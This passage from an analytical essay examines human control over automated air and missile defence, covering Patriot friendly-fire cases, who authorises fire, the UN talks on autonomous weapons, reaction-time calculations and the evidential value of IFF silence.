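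In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes a new setting, Weapon Safe, as a replacement for leaving launchers on standby. When it is on, Patriot fires at a track only after an operator explicitly agrees, so in practice the battery is in semi-automatic mode. This addresses the weakness that the F-18 incident exposed, because readying a launcher no longer amounts to permission to fire, although an operator who believes a false label can still consent to the shot.

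Commanders had already imposed a cruder limit during the war. After the loss of the F-18, they barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

The Army also tried moving the decision to fire away from the battery, where two people in a van made it. In 2006 it tested a Fire Coordination Center at the battalion's command post, modelled on the combat centre of an Aegis cruiser, and new software meant to correct many of the faults of 2003. Crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, tracks disappeared, network links failed, and the conditions that had led to friendly fire in Iraq recurred far too often. By 2017 the Army had added oversight to the chain of decisions, but Hawley does not say whether it kept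 the centre in this form.

Progress on training was slower. Hawley's team showed the Army a course built around repeated practice on hard cases with expert instructors. Units gained access to the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. Crews now learn to question and check the system's labels. In 2011, the Pentagon's head of operational testing still thought Patriot demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

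### Who may release a Patriot now

Before the shootings, the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, but batteries could fire in self-defence without its approval. The battalion's command centre gave the order that led to the loss of the F-18. Afterwards, according to Hawley, Patriot units could not fire, even in self-defence, unless the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved it.

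A ban on self-defence is hard to reconcile with the standing US rules, under which unit commanders always keep that right. The Air Force may have meant that a Patriot label alone was no longer enough evidence of an attack, but Hawley does not explain how the Air Force justified the order.

Hawley wrote in January 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force kept engagement authority for every Patriot shot. That policy is much stricter than the joint manual's advice on ballistic missiles, but both accounts could be accurate, since the manual gives general guidance and Hawley describes what he saw in practice. His statement seems to be the latest detailed public account.

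On 23 June 2025, US and Qatari Patriot batteries defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles, and nobody on the base was hurt, according to U.S. Central Command's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid* (2025) reports that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it the largest single launch of Patriot interceptors in US history. The armed forces have apparently not disclosed which mode the US crews used or who released their fire.

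### Whether a higher headquarters would know better

The loss of the Tornado is good evidence for keeping authority with those who have the fullest air picture. The British board thought that a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly. But before the loss of the F-18, the combined reports from two batteries made staff at the higher command post more confident in a false conclusion.

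A headquarters gains little from a second report if both contain the same error. Suppose two radars each wrongly report a missile once in 1,000 friendly flights. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same flight once in a million flights. If one source of interference affects both radars in the same way, they may both be wrong once in 1,000, and the second report adds no evidence. An IFF reply or a track from a radar aircraft would be more useful because it comes from different equipment. The Defense Science Board found that the links needed to combine such evidence were largely missing in 2003. Moving authority upwards without fixing these links would have given the decision to people who knew little more than the battery's crew.

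Central permission also requires working communications. The Army's 2003 briefing says "Every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units", but an enemy can create them by jamming communications. Headquarters has to choose between leaving an isolated battery unable to defend itself and letting it fire with worse information than any other unit has. Under the Air Force's later restrictions, the crew that shot down the Tornado would have had to hold fire, and both airmen would probably have lived. But if the crew had held fire against a real anti-radiation missile, it might have destroyed their radar or killed them.

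Even with good communications, asking permission takes time. In an invented example, a request passes from the battery to the battalion, then to the Army's fire control officer and the sector commander, and the answer returns the same way. At ten seconds each, these six messages would use up the whole minute that the British board thought the Tornado's crew had. On Hawley's estimate of less than ten seconds, the request would barely have reached the battalion. He says the Air Force's order effectively took Patriot "out of the fight", and that the order did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop.

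It would be more practical for headquarters to control the mode than to approve each shot. When warned of a missile launch, headquarters could clear friendly aircraft from the area, permit automatic fire at ballistic missiles for a few minutes and then withdraw the permission. This keeps the decision with the people who know where friendly aircraft are, and the battery does not have to ask again while missiles are arriving. This arrangement still depends on the computer to tell missiles from aircraft, so clearing the airspace matters more than limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles.

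### Mass attacks and Hawley's later doubts

A large missile attack is the hardest case for anyone who wants automatic fire to be rare. If 20 missiles arrive within two minutes, a crew has six seconds for each, and pausing to check the system's label for one delays the response to the rest. Hawley says he does not oppose automatic air defence and that an attack by many ballistic missiles clearly requires it. Operators can be overwhelmed if they trust the system too little, although too much trust can also lead them to miss its mistakes.

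His answer is to match the mode to the situation. Automatic fire seems easiest to justify in a case like Al Udeid in 2025, where the attack consisted of ballistic missiles and the base was nearly empty. It is much harder to justify when an attack mixes missiles, drones and aircraft while friendly pilots are overhead. The Defense Science Board warned in 2005 that future wars would probably involve such attacks.

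Kuwait faced such an attack in March 2026. Its air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during combat with Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays reports that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, so this was probably not a Patriot failure. The incident shows that forces can still misidentify friendly aircraft in a mixed attack, possibly even when a pilot fires the weapons.

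If automatic mode is kept for emergencies, crews will have little experience of its mistakes and will first meet many of them during a large attack, a problem that Hawley's own research helps to explain. Regular exercises in automatic mode, with the launchers unable to fire, would help. They would have to include surprises, because Hawley found that crews still made errors like those of 2003 when a test departed from its script.

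By 2017 he had come to doubt that training could solve the problem. He was "no longer sure" what adequate training would mean for people supervising a system like Patriot, and thought it unreasonable in many respects to expect them to supervise it reliably. He wrote that a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one, regardless of the rules on human control. The Army had often treated the requirement for human control as met if "a warm body" was at the console.

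These doubts strengthen the case for using automatic mode rarely, but they also mean that commanders who do allow it can rely less on the crew to step in. A headquarters that releases automatic fire during a mass attack should assume that the crew will miss most of the system's errors. Before giving permission, it needs to know which friendly aircraft are within Patriot's range and whether they can get out in time.

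## The view that a person must judge each engagement

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, scholars of international politics, share Hawley's doubts about supervision. They argue that decades of automated air defence have left operators with only a nominal role in decisions to fire, and that governments, by accepting this, have lowered the standard of human control for weapons generally. In their view, a person must judge each engagement as it happens and know enough to be able to refuse it.

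They defend a standard called meaningful human control, a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. It has no agreed definition. Bode and Watts divide it into three parts: the technology, the conditions in which people use it, and the interaction between operator and machine. They consider the interaction decisive because it is the only part that concerns control at the moment of firing. A captain who approves an Aegis doctrine statement months before an engagement controls the conditions of use, which Bode and Watts consider insufficient.

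### What the 2021 study did and found

In the study, which Drone Wars UK helped to publish, Bode and Watts catalogue the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems from around the world. They then examine four systems whose crews shot down the wrong aircraft. These were Patriot in 2003 and the systems that destroyed three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020.

They conclude that human control has become meaningless in two senses. During an engagement, operators may have no real chance to deliberate, because the system works too fast, its tasks are too complex and the demands on operators are too great. Control has also lost meaning over the years, as each newly automated task has taken a little more of the decision away from people.

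Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, traces this trend to the 1960s, when designers worried that existing defences could not react in time to low-flying anti-ship missiles. In the French Crotale system, for example, software makes all the decisions in detecting and tracking a target. The operator has limited time to override the software's choice of sensor.

The study's most ambitious claim is about norms, or shared understandings of what is appropriate. No government announced that a few seconds of supervision was enough, but Bode and Watts argue that officials came to treat it as normal as more armed forces bought and used these systems. Accidents led to some changes in operating practice, such as Patriot's Weapon Safe setting, but not to a basic rethink of whether to keep adding automation. Diplomats who try to agree on a strict rule may therefore find that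 military practice has already set a looser one.

The evidence that militaries have come to accept less human control over air defence systems is mixed. The Pentagon's 2023 directive supports the claim, since it exempts many defensive systems from the senior review that most new autonomous weapons need. But US commanders restricted the Army's Patriot batteries after they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, which shows that a military can also tighten control over a system it has used for years.

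The study is better evidence that operators face these difficulties than of how often they do. Bode and Watts relied on open sources, which reveal little about everyday use, and chose their four cases because something had gone wrong. To show that passive supervision causes disasters, they would have to compare these crews with others whose engagements went well. If the successful crews were just as passive, passivity alone could not explain the failures. Automation also did not always cause the error, since Aegis correctly showed the Iranian airliner climbing in 1988.

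### Three conditions for control

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control by an operator:

- Understanding the system: the operator knows how it chooses targets and where it is weak, for example in classifying tracks.
- Understanding the situation: the operator knows enough about what is happening around the target.
- Being able to question the machine's choice: the operator can examine it instead of trusting it too readily.

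The operator must also be able to abort the attack. Bode and Watts want international law to make the three conditions a hard limit on the development of autonomous weapons.

These conditions are much stricter than a rule that a person must press the button. According to the British account, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves, but they had no training in false alarms and no data link to other radars. They did not meet the first two conditions, so they had little basis for questioning the computer's label. Semi-automatic mode can therefore also fail to meet this standard. Bode says that operators of current systems may authorise specific attacks but still lack control of adequate quality.

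Bode and Watts regard better training as necessary but do not think it can solve the problem. They argue that armed forces have unintentionally set operators up to fail, and that enforcing the conditions would relieve some of the pressure on operators.

An operator can meet the first condition months before a battle and, with good communications, the second in the minutes before an attack. The third is harder to meet because it applies to a particular target. If a missile is only seconds away, the operator may have no time to question anything. A strict reading of the conditions would then rule out automatic fire in the emergencies that navies and armies built it for.

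### Why air defence matters for other weapons

Since 2023, Bode has extended the argument to AI software that helps commanders choose targets and to loitering munitions, which are uncrewed aircraft that circle an area and then explode on a target. At least 15 armed forces have loitering munitions. Most manufacturers say that a person approves or supervises each attack, but many also hint that their products could attack without a person doing so.

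The Turkish-made Kargu-2 shows how hard such statements are to check. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it without human supervision to attack militias in 2020. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission, but it had earlier advertised the weapon as having both autonomous and manual modes.

Bode points out that governments have endorsed human control or oversight in several political declarations without saying how much is enough. She thinks military practice supplies the answer, and air defence has the longest record of practice. She worries that a level of supervision people accepted for stopping missiles will come to seem adequate for weapons that target vehicles or people.

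### Other arguments for human control

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini give three reasons for human control over individual attacks. A person can stop a malfunction before it does harm, can answer for the result and, unlike a machine, can make a moral decision about taking life. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they propose strict control as the default, with looser control only where states have agreed on an exception. Defences that fire only at incoming objects are a natural candidate for an exception. The moral reason hardly applies when the target is a mortar round, although a malfunction could still endanger people nearby.

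The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) puts more weight on restricting what autonomous weapons may attack. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. These objects are much less likely than others to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning, by contrast, may be carrying only civilians in the afternoon.

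Missile defence fits easily within the ICRC's proposal. Enemy warplanes would presumably count as military by nature too, so a Patriot battery could still fire at them automatically. An airliner would be off limits, but in practice the rule would protect it only if the system or its crew could tell it from a warplane.

Campaigners want a treaty with a general duty to maintain meaningful human control, and Bode and Watts support them. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, reports that by August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from a text that diplomats had been drafting in Geneva.

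### Defensive systems in the UN talks

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is a draft dated 18 December from a group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator has set the target's parameters. Phalanx, Iron Dome and Aegis in Auto-Special therefore seem to fit the description. But the draft also mentions "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", so governments could exempt missile defence later.

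The draft requires "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. Among other measures, it asks states to:

- have a person assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command
- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters
- make sure that people can deactivate the system in time, or that it can disable itself

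None of these measures requires a person to approve each target. A captain who activates a narrow doctrine statement for 20 minutes could satisfy all of them, so the draft is closer to the view that the commander decides in advance. It does overlap with Bode and Watts's conditions in its provisions that states should train operators in a system's limitations, provide interfaces they can understand and reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much.

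At the group's last session, on 31 August 2026, governments disagreed about whether the description should cover defensive systems. Czechia warned against automatically including defences that must react quickly to incoming "material threats", naming air and missile defence and systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire. Bangladesh argued that people should determine the specific targets as well as the category of target. Cameroon said that human design and programming do not by themselves amount to meaningful control when a weapon fires. These statements come from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript.

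The delegates also argued about time. Ireland pointed out that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system runs and the further it travels. The same problem affects an Aegis statement that a captain leaves active for months. The chair proposed that a system should fall outside the description only if people had determined both the target and the moment of engagement. The United Nations transcript shows that Israel objected the next day, arguing that people have made the critical judgement once they have determined the specific target. China said the change would include many weapons that are not autonomous, since some weapons dating back to the First World War also go off at a moment the operator cannot know in advance.

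On 4 September, the chair put on record the group's understanding that the description depends on what a system can do. The group had not adopted proposals to base it on a system's purpose or primary function. According to the United Nations transcript, a system falls outside the description if the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined the target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. It falls within the description if they have set only a category of target and the system picks the objects within that category. The table applies this understanding to air defence. Its results are inferences, since the chair did not discuss these cases.

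| What a person decides | Example | Lethal autonomous weapon system? |
|---|---|---|
| One target | A Patriot operator approves fire at a single track | Probably not |
| A specific group | An officer orders fire at a particular formation of bombers | Probably not |
| A category | A captain activates Auto-Special for low, fast objects from the north-west | Yes |

The same Patriot battery could therefore fit the description in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction but exempts local defences, which the chair's understanding does not.

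Türkiye put its interpretation of the report on record before the group adopted it. It said that the references to human control create no new legal standards and do not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person has already authorised. Under that interpretation, a ship could use Phalanx in automatic mode.

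The group adopted its final report by consensus the same day, as its chair later told a United Nations committee preparing the convention's review conference. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The review conference did not start those negotiations. Early in the week of 16 November, a clear majority of states backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By early Saturday, supporters had weakened the proposal several times to win over Russia and the United States. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. This account comes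 from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold favours a treaty and thinks its supporters must now look outside the convention.

The new process also runs by consensus, so any government that wants missile defence exempted can block a text that covers it. Until the talks produce a binding agreement, each state will continue to decide how much judgement its air defence crews must exercise.

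### The case for exempting missile defence

Supporters of automatic defence can fairly reply to Bode and Watts that most of the targets are rockets, shells and missiles with nobody on board, and that the weapons protect a limited area. Requiring a person to approve every shot may also cause delay without adding any judgement. When mortar rounds are falling on a base, a C-RAM operator usually has no information about an individual round that is not already in the computer. If 20 rounds arrive in quick succession, the operator will probably approve all 20 shots without thinking. People make the useful decisions earlier, when they mark out safe firing zones and check where friendly helicopters are flying.

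Bode and Watts accept that air defence systems work within controlled parameters and environments, but they argue that these limits do not guarantee human control, because crews have still had serious problems exercising it. They also regard the three conditions as a line that developers should not cross, which implies that a lack of time does not justify dropping the human judgement. Their main recommendations are that governments disclose how crews operate guns like Phalanx and that treaty rules cover how operators and machines interact. These recommendations do not include retiring such guns.

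This answer is convincing for Patriot and Aegis but much less so for C-RAM. All of the study's failure cases involved missiles that destroyed aircraft with people on board, not guns firing at shells or rockets, so the study gives little reason to think that a person should approve each C-RAM shot.

A narrow exemption would also weaken the concern about precedent. Czechia's wording would cover air and missile defence systems as a group, including those that can shoot down airliners. States could instead exempt only fire at uncrewed objects, so that Patriot crews could use automatic mode against ballistic missiles but would have to judge each engagement of an aircraft. Even that exemption would have covered the Patriot shots that killed three airmen in 2003, because the crews thought they were firing at missiles.

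## Whether there is time for a person to decide

The case for exempting missile defence from a human check rests largely on time, but the time available varies greatly with the threat.

### A missile coming over the horizon

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile that is still behind the curve of the earth. The distance in kilometres at which the missile comes into view is about

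4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radar waves in normal air. For an antenna 16 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is 4.12 × (4 + 2.24), or about 26 km. A missile flying at 305 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 84 seconds. At 680 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, it takes 38 seconds.

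The crew cannot spend all of this time deciding. The radar has to detect the missile several times to form a reliable track, and the interceptor needs time to reach the missile while it is still well away from the ship. The table uses illustrative figures of ten seconds for detection and tracking and 700 metres a second for the interceptor's average speed.

| | Missile at 305 m/s | Missile at 680 m/s |
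|---|---|---|
| Time from the horizon to the ship | 84 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Time left to decide, if the interceptor meets the missile 5 km away | 51 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Time left to decide, if the interceptor meets the missile 10 km away | 27 seconds | None |

Meeting the missile 10 km away gives the crew a chance to fire again if the first interceptor misses. Against the slower missile, they would have about nine seconds to see the result and launch a second interceptor.

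In Galluch's demonstration on the Aegis simulator, a Semi-Auto engagement took less than half a minute, so a practised crew could probably stop the slower missile without using automatic mode. They might manage one shot against the faster one. If a coastline or rough sea delayed the track by another 15 seconds, they would have no time to decide.

A ship can gain time by using other radars. A radar aircraft at 9,000 metres has a horizon about 400 km away, although its radar may not detect a small missile at that distance. If the aircraft sent the ship a track of the faster missile when the missile was 60 km from the ship, the crew would gain about 50 seconds. The argument from speed is therefore much stronger for a ship on its own than for one with a good link to an aircraft.

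### How long crews say they have

Commander Jeremy Robertson, captain of the destroyer USS Carney, told reporters when his ship returned from the Red Sea in May 2024 that responding to an anti-ship ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time the crew had to detect the missile, judge whether it was coming towards them and within reach, decide how to engage it, and make sure nobody was out on deck.

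Robertson's figure applies only to anti-ship ballistic missiles, not to the cruise missiles and drones that the Houthis also launched. He called the ballistic missiles much faster than anything else, according to Stancy's *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*. The horizon does not explain his figure, because a ballistic missile climbs high enough for radar to detect it from far away.

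Neither report says exactly when the nine to 20 seconds begin or which Aegis setting the crew used. Robertson stressed his confidence in the tactical action officers and watch teams, and said that the crew carried out their pre-planned responses. This suggests that people acted within those seconds but had made many of the decisions beforehand.

Several sources give figures for other threats. *Army, Navy team up to protect Victory Base Complex* (Hiatt, 2010) describes C-RAM crews at a US base in Iraq. Israeli officers gave estimates in The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control* and Ynet News' *Trigger fingers*. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, lists flight times for two Iraqi ballistic missiles.

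| Threat | Reported time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets and mortar rounds fired at a base in Iraq | 3 to 30 seconds | The C-RAM crew's time to react |
| Rockets fired at Israel | Usually 3 to 15 seconds | An Iron Dome officer's time to decide |
| Anti-ship ballistic missile in the Red Sea | 9 to 20 seconds | The Carney crew's response |
| Drone from Gaza, 2014 | 10 to 45 seconds | A Patriot officer's response, including a call to the head of the air force |
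| Al Samoud ballistic missile | 3 to 4 minutes | The whole flight |
| Al Hussein ballistic missile | 6 to 7 minutes | The whole flight |

Patriot crews in 1991 found that Scuds, the family to which the Al Hussein belongs, came too fast for semi-automatic mode, although the full ballistic missile flights seem to leave plenty of time. Bertuccelli allows 20 seconds for detecting the launch, 10 to 60 seconds for identification, and 20 seconds for choosing a launcher and loading data into the interceptor. These steps take at most 100 seconds, which would leave at least 80 seconds of the shortest flight for the interceptor. The crews probably had less time because a battery's own radar picks up only the last part of the flight. A crew can use the earlier minutes only if satellites or other radars send a warning.

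Junior officers can sometimes ask permission to fire even when a threat leaves very little time. In 2014, Lieutenant Ron Shavit spotted a drone from Gaza on his Patriot battery's radar, radioed the commander of the Israeli Air Force and got approval to fire. But Second Lieutenant Chen Shaked, who launched an Arrow interceptor at a missile from Syria in 2017, said he could not consult anyone because the missile might have hit before he got an answer. According to *The IDF Soldiers Operating the Arrow Air Defense System* (Ohana, 2025), one person also ultimately decides when to launch at missiles from Yemen or Iran.

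Shavit's call shows that a direct line to the right commander can be much quicker than a request that passes through every level of headquarters. This supports the view that a higher headquarters should release fire, at least against a single drone. A direct line would work less well if several batteries called the same commander at once.

### C-RAM: the officer's command and the automatic warning

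At the base Hiatt describes, radars detected a rocket or mortar round almost as soon as it was launched and predicted where it would land. Soldiers in an engagement centre then processed the track. If the airspace was clear and the object met the criteria for a rocket or mortar round, an officer called the battle captain gave the command to fire, and the soldiers fired the guns remotely. Kenney (2012), in *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, also describes a human operator who certifies the target before the gun fires.

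Other public sources describe the gun as more independent. The U.S. Army's 2022 manual on short-range air defence says the gun's radar provides "autonomous target detection and engagement", but also describes a separate control system that sends the gun engagement commands. Both can be true if the gun can find and follow a target by itself but normally waits for a command. SIPRI, however, assumed that guns of this kind usually run in automatic mode. It is also unclear whether the battle captain approves fire at each incoming round or releases the gun for a whole attack. If the captain releases it for a whole attack, the gun would be in automatic mode for every round after the first.

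Automatic fire helps only within a narrow range of warning times, and the choice of mode matters most when the crew has perhaps five to ten seconds. In an exercise that the U.S. Army (2013) describes, the gun needed a four-second burst to destroy a mortar round. Three seconds' warning would therefore probably be too little in any mode, while 30 seconds gives the battle captain time to check for helicopters.

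C-RAM also protects people without firing. Corbett, Beigh and Thompson judge in *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar (C-RAM) Joint Intercept Capability* (2012) that its loudspeaker warnings do the most to save lives. The warnings are automatic and give people up to 15 seconds to lie down or reach a bunker. One task force issued 589 successful warnings and made 24 intercepts. Many rounds land outside the area the gun can cover.

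According to the manual, warnings normally sound only in the danger zone, so the rest of the base can keep working. A false warning wastes time and may make people less careful, but a gun that fires by mistake could shoot down a helicopter. Commanders can therefore automate the warning without deciding whether the gun should fire by itself.

### Iron Dome: a recommendation and a few seconds

Iron Dome's software does most of the calculation before it involves the operator. According to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, it plots each rocket's path and marks those that threaten a protected area. Within a few seconds it compares more than 800 ways of intercepting each one, taking account of friendly aircraft and no-fire zones. It then recommends the best option and prompts the operator to authorise the launch, choose another plan or override the system. Janes' *Iron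 Dome sustains interception rate* notes that the system's reported success rate of about 90 percent excludes rockets it does not engage because they are heading for unprotected areas.

The officers' accounts of the timing agree fairly well. Lieutenant Dima Kisilov told Ynet News that he had 15 seconds at most to decide, and usually less. When four rockets flew towards Eilat in 2017, he had just enough time to ask a technician what his screen showed. The whole event took 14 seconds. The IDF's *The Faces Behind the Success of the Iron Dome* puts the time for the decision at less than seven seconds. People on the ground have between 15 and 90 seconds to reach shelter, depending on how far they live from Gaza, according to DW's *How Israel's air defense system works*.

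Public sources differ on whether Iron Dome has an automatic mode. Kisilov said there was "no such thing as auto-pilot", and Israel Today reports that soldiers always make the final decision. But *A Laws of War Review of Contemporary Land-Based Missile Defence System* (Block, 2017) describes an "automated setting", under human supervision, designed for large and unpredictable attacks. SIPRI also thought the system could fire without approval. In AFCEA's *Iron Dome and the Next Anti-Missile Weapon*, an Israeli legal scholar calls Iron Dome the closest thing to real automation, although the article also says the system makes recommendations to its operators.

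Most likely, the system can fire automatically but crews normally approve each launch. The officers know the everyday practice but may not be free to discuss a setting for emergencies. Block relies on published literature and the manufacturer's marketing, which are better evidence of what the system can do than of how crews use it.

The few seconds allowed for approval may not be enough to catch an error. In March 2018, Iron Dome mistook machine-gun fire in Gaza for rockets. *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018) reports that Israel's air defence chief, Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, said the crew had five seconds to decide. His forces had made the system more sensitive because they expected unrest, and he defended the battery commander's decision to fire. Ahronheim reports that the system fired ten interceptors, but Gross, in *$1 million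 worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, reports about 20.

A guided interceptor also gives the defence some time to decide after launch. Ynet News' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) reports that when gunfire triggered a similar false alarm that year, the interceptor exploded in mid-air once it became clear there was no target. A crew short of time could therefore launch first and keep checking while the interceptor is in flight. On the assumptions used above for a ship, this would give them another seven to 14 seconds. It would not work for C-RAM, since nobody can recall the gun's shells.

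### Slow targets and large attacks

Most drones are too slow for speed alone to justify automatic fire. A drone flying at an altitude of 100 metres and a speed of 50 metres a second would cross a ship's radar horizon about 58 km away and take 19 minutes to reach the ship. A small drone may reflect too little radar energy for the crew to see it that early, but even at 10 km it is more than three minutes away. An Iron Dome officer told The Jerusalem Post that he had asked a superior for permission before shooting down an enemy drone.

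Crewed aircraft also usually leave time for a person to decide, although they can attack from a distance. An aircraft detected at 150 km and approaching at 250 metres a second takes more than five minutes to come within 70 km, roughly the range of the Exocets that hit the Stark. An aircraft that appears from behind a mountain leaves less time. But crews ordinarily have the most time to examine targets with people on board, so even a crew that engages missiles automatically can usually approve each shot at an aircraft.

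Automation can also give people more time to decide. Manara Magazine (2026) reports that automated decision support across Israel's defences shortens the time between identifying a target and intercepting it. If software plans an interception five seconds faster, a commander can use those seconds to fire sooner or to let an officer examine the target for longer.

ARI notes that an operator first has to perceive what is there, then understand it and anticipate what it will do. It also warns that a five-second minimum for decisions would put US forces at a disadvantage against an enemy whose systems engage at machine speed. For air defence, the effect of such a minimum depends on the threat. In five seconds, a missile at 305 metres a second travels about 1.5 km of the 26 km from the horizon, so a crew could usually wait that long. A C-RAM crew with three seconds' warning would run out of time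 before the minimum had passed.

Saturation is a better argument for automatic fire at slow targets. Suppose 30 drones are all 10 km away and will arrive in 200 seconds. An officer who spends 15 seconds on each can examine only 13 in that time, even without counting the interceptors' flight time. Colonel Marc Pelini, a US counter-drone official, said in ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021) that one person might be too slow against a swarm.

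During a large attack, defenders have much less time for each rocket than daily averages suggest. In May 2021, militants in Gaza fired 4,070 rockets in ten days, an average of one every three and a half minutes. But they launched as many as 130 in a single attack, according to CEPA. If that attack lasted five minutes and half the rockets were heading for empty land, the defenders would have had less than five seconds for each of the rest. On 7 October 2023, Hamas fired around 3,000 rockets in four hours, or about one every five seconds. Several batteries shared the work, but the officer who took command of one of them told The Jerusalem Post that she acted on training and instinct.

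Commanders have other ways to deal with saturation. They can add officers and divide the sky among them, or let one person approve fire at a whole formation. With three officers, the crew in the drone example could examine all 30 drones. Group approval also works well when the drones arrive together, but it is riskier if friendly aircraft, including drones, are near them.

Automatic fire also cannot make up for a shortage of interceptors. Block cites an estimate that Iron Dome has a secret saturation point, beyond which it cannot respond to more rockets. Robertson said his ship had a limited supply of missiles, so his crew learned to use the five-inch gun against some targets. When interceptors are short, firing faster at everything may leave none for the most dangerous missile. The person or software has to choose targets well, which may take longer than approving a shot.

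*What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) argues that if a system works better without an operator, adding one is hard to defend on safety grounds. Davidovic names ship self-defence as a case where a person may make the result worse. She also warns that human oversight can be an illusion even when there is enough time, because developers adjust displays and training until operators accept the answer the developers consider right.

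A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) proposes judging human control across the whole engagement process, rather than mainly by what an operator can do after switching the weapon on. That is sensible for a mortar round or a supersonic missile, but for a drone three minutes away it could become an excuse not to use the time the crew has.

Armed forces could settle much of this question by publishing times from real engagements. For each type of threat, the records would need to show when a radar first detected the object, when the track became reliable, when the system requested approval, when a person gave it, and when the interceptor launched and reached the target. They should also include the mode, the number of other tracks on the screen, and every case in which an operator refused approval. Crews could then face the same simulated attacks with and without the need for human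 approval, with some friendly aircraft and false tracks among the missiles. The results would show how many missiles get through because a person has to approve each shot, and how many wrong shots that person stops.

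## Whether a human check prevents mistaken shots

Requiring a person to approve each shot prevents mistakes only if they can recognise some of the wrong targets that the system's criteria let through. How hard this is depends partly on what share of the aircraft in the area are hostile, which no radar display shows.

### How much a silent aircraft reveals

Suppose there are 100 tracks near a battery, 98 of them friendly and two hostile. Suppose also that 5 percent of friendly aircraft fail to answer an IFF query and that no hostile aircraft answers. (All the figures in this example are invented.) On average, 4.9 friendly aircraft and both hostile ones will be silent, so the chance that a silent track is hostile is

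2 ÷ (2 + 4.9) = 29 percent

A crew that fired at every track that did not reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query would shoot at more than two friendly aircraft for each enemy. An operator who knows that IFF works for 95 percent of friendly aircraft may mistakenly feel 95 percent sure that an aircraft that does not reply is an enemy.

Further evidence can greatly change the probability that a track is hostile. The odds start at 2 to 98. A hostile aircraft is 20 times as likely to be silent as a friendly one (100 percent against 5 percent), so silence raises the odds to 40 to 98, which is the same 29 percent. If 90 percent of hostile aircraft and 10 percent of friendly aircraft fly straight at the base from outside the agreed return route, a silent track doing so has odds nine times higher, at 360 to 98, or 79 percent. A third clue that also raised the odds ninefold would bring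 the probability to 97 percent.

This multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent, which here means that silent friendly aircraft are no more likely than other friendly aircraft to leave the route. In a battle they probably are more likely to leave it, because damage that disables a transponder also gives the pilot a reason to take the shortest way home. If half of the silent friendly aircraft fly straight at the base, the second clue raises the probability of a hostile track to only 42 percent.

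The mix of aircraft matters just as much. If 50 of the 100 tracks were hostile, a silent track would be 95 percent likely to be an enemy, even with no other evidence. The same rule can therefore be reckless on a quiet day, reasonable during a raid, and reckless again half an hour later, when the attackers have gone and friendly aircraft are coming home.

An operator's judgement helps most when the operator knows something that the criteria did not include, such as a radio call from a damaged bomber. An operator who only rechecks the missing identification reply and the heading has no new evidence and will usually agree with the computer.

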